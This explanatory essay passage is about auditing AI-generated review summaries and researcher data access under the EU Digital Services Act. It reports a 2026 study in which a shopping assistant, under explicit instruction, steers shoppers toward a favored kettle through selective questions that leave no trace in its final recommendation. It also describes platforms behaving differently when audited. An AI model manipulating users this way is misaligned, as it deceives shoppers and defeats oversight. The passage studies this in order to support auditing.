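The page may not show every review that customers wrote. Suppose a platform deletes 20 of the kettle's 30 unfavorable reviews and leaves all 70 favorable ones. A summary that is 87.5% positive would match the visible reviews. To catch this, an auditor would need the deleted reviews and the platform's reasons for deleting them, because a platform should remove fakes.

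Because summaries change, an auditor who collects them in March and the reviews in May could mistake an outdated summary for a distorted one. The auditor therefore needs to date each summary and copy the reviews on the same day. If summaries are personalized, the audit above would need about 13,400 of them in each group to test ten types of shopper separately.

A chatbot can steer users before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a shopping assistant that could favor a product only through the questions it asked. If the favored kettle is fast, for example, the assistant might ask how quickly the water needs to boil and never ask about the lid. The shopper's answers would be truthful and the recommendation would follow from them, so an audit of the final text would find nothing wrong. In the test, a mild instruction to serve commercial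 interests had no effect, but an explicit instruction to steer through questions had one.

A platform may also behave better when it knows it is being audited. It could recognize an auditor's accounts by their unusual browsing, or give researchers a different version from the one shoppers see. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on AI product recommendations has used developer interfaces rather than the products consumers use, and questions written by researchers. A platform would find it harder to anticipate copies of summaries donated by ordinary shoppers, but the donors might over-represent shoppers who already distrust the site.

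Platforms can dispute any audit standard once they see the results. A company whose summaries don't reflect how often reviewers made each point can reply that it aimed to be useful, and one whose summary omits a product's dangerous handle can reply that only two reviewers mentioned it. Auditors can limit such arguments by publishing their rules in advance. For example, they could check whether summaries include every complaint made by at least 5% of reviewers and every report of injury.

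### Who can get the data?

The Digital Services Act gives researchers and regulators rights to data from platforms and search engines that reach at least a tenth of the EU's population each month. Peers lists Google, Booking.com, Zalando, AliExpress and Temu among these companies, and ChatGPT and Reddit were added in August 2026. Amazon challenged its designation in court, lost, and has appealed.

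Article 40 gives researchers separate routes to public and non-public data. To get public data, such as visible summaries and reviews, they apply to the platform. They don't need to work for a university or live in the EU, according to Tech Policy Press, which cites the European Commission's decision against X. In that decision, the Commission also found that charging for access can unlawfully restrict research.

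The rules for access to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) requires applicants to belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator then has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide whether to send the platform a formal request, but it can extend this deadline.

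The regulation lists examples of data that researchers may request, including several that an audit of summaries needs. The results of A/B tests could show whether a company chose a summarizer because it increased sales. Archives of moderated content could reveal deleted reviews, and data on the prices and quantities of goods could show what happened to sales. A platform can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, but it can ask for stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to work inside a secure system.

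This route has produced little so far. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission. They had approved none by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Weller also described platforms' catalogs of available data as superficial, so researchers often have to guess what to ask for. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) share lessons from their rejected application to help others.

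Researchers must also show that their project concerns a "systemic risk" to the EU. The Act counts harm to consumer protection among these risks, so a study of millions of misleading summaries might qualify, though a study of a single one almost certainly wouldn't.

Regulators have stronger powers. They can demand data to check whether a platform complies with the Act, and the platform must explain its algorithms to them. A regulator could therefore ask how a summarizer selects reviews and whether it uses commission rates, but only if the question relates to the platform's duties under the Act.

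The largest platforms must also undergo independent audits. Scott and Jahangir point out that these audits measure companies against the Act's list of risks and don't establish whether users are safe. Auditors do sometimes give bad marks, as when FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to introduce site-wide age checks. The repeat failure suggests that a bad audit won't change a company's behavior unless a penalty follows.

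Access is harder to get elsewhere. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that British researchers can't properly check whether platforms' safety measures work. X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool in 2024. Both companies had offered access voluntarily, so they were free to withdraw it.
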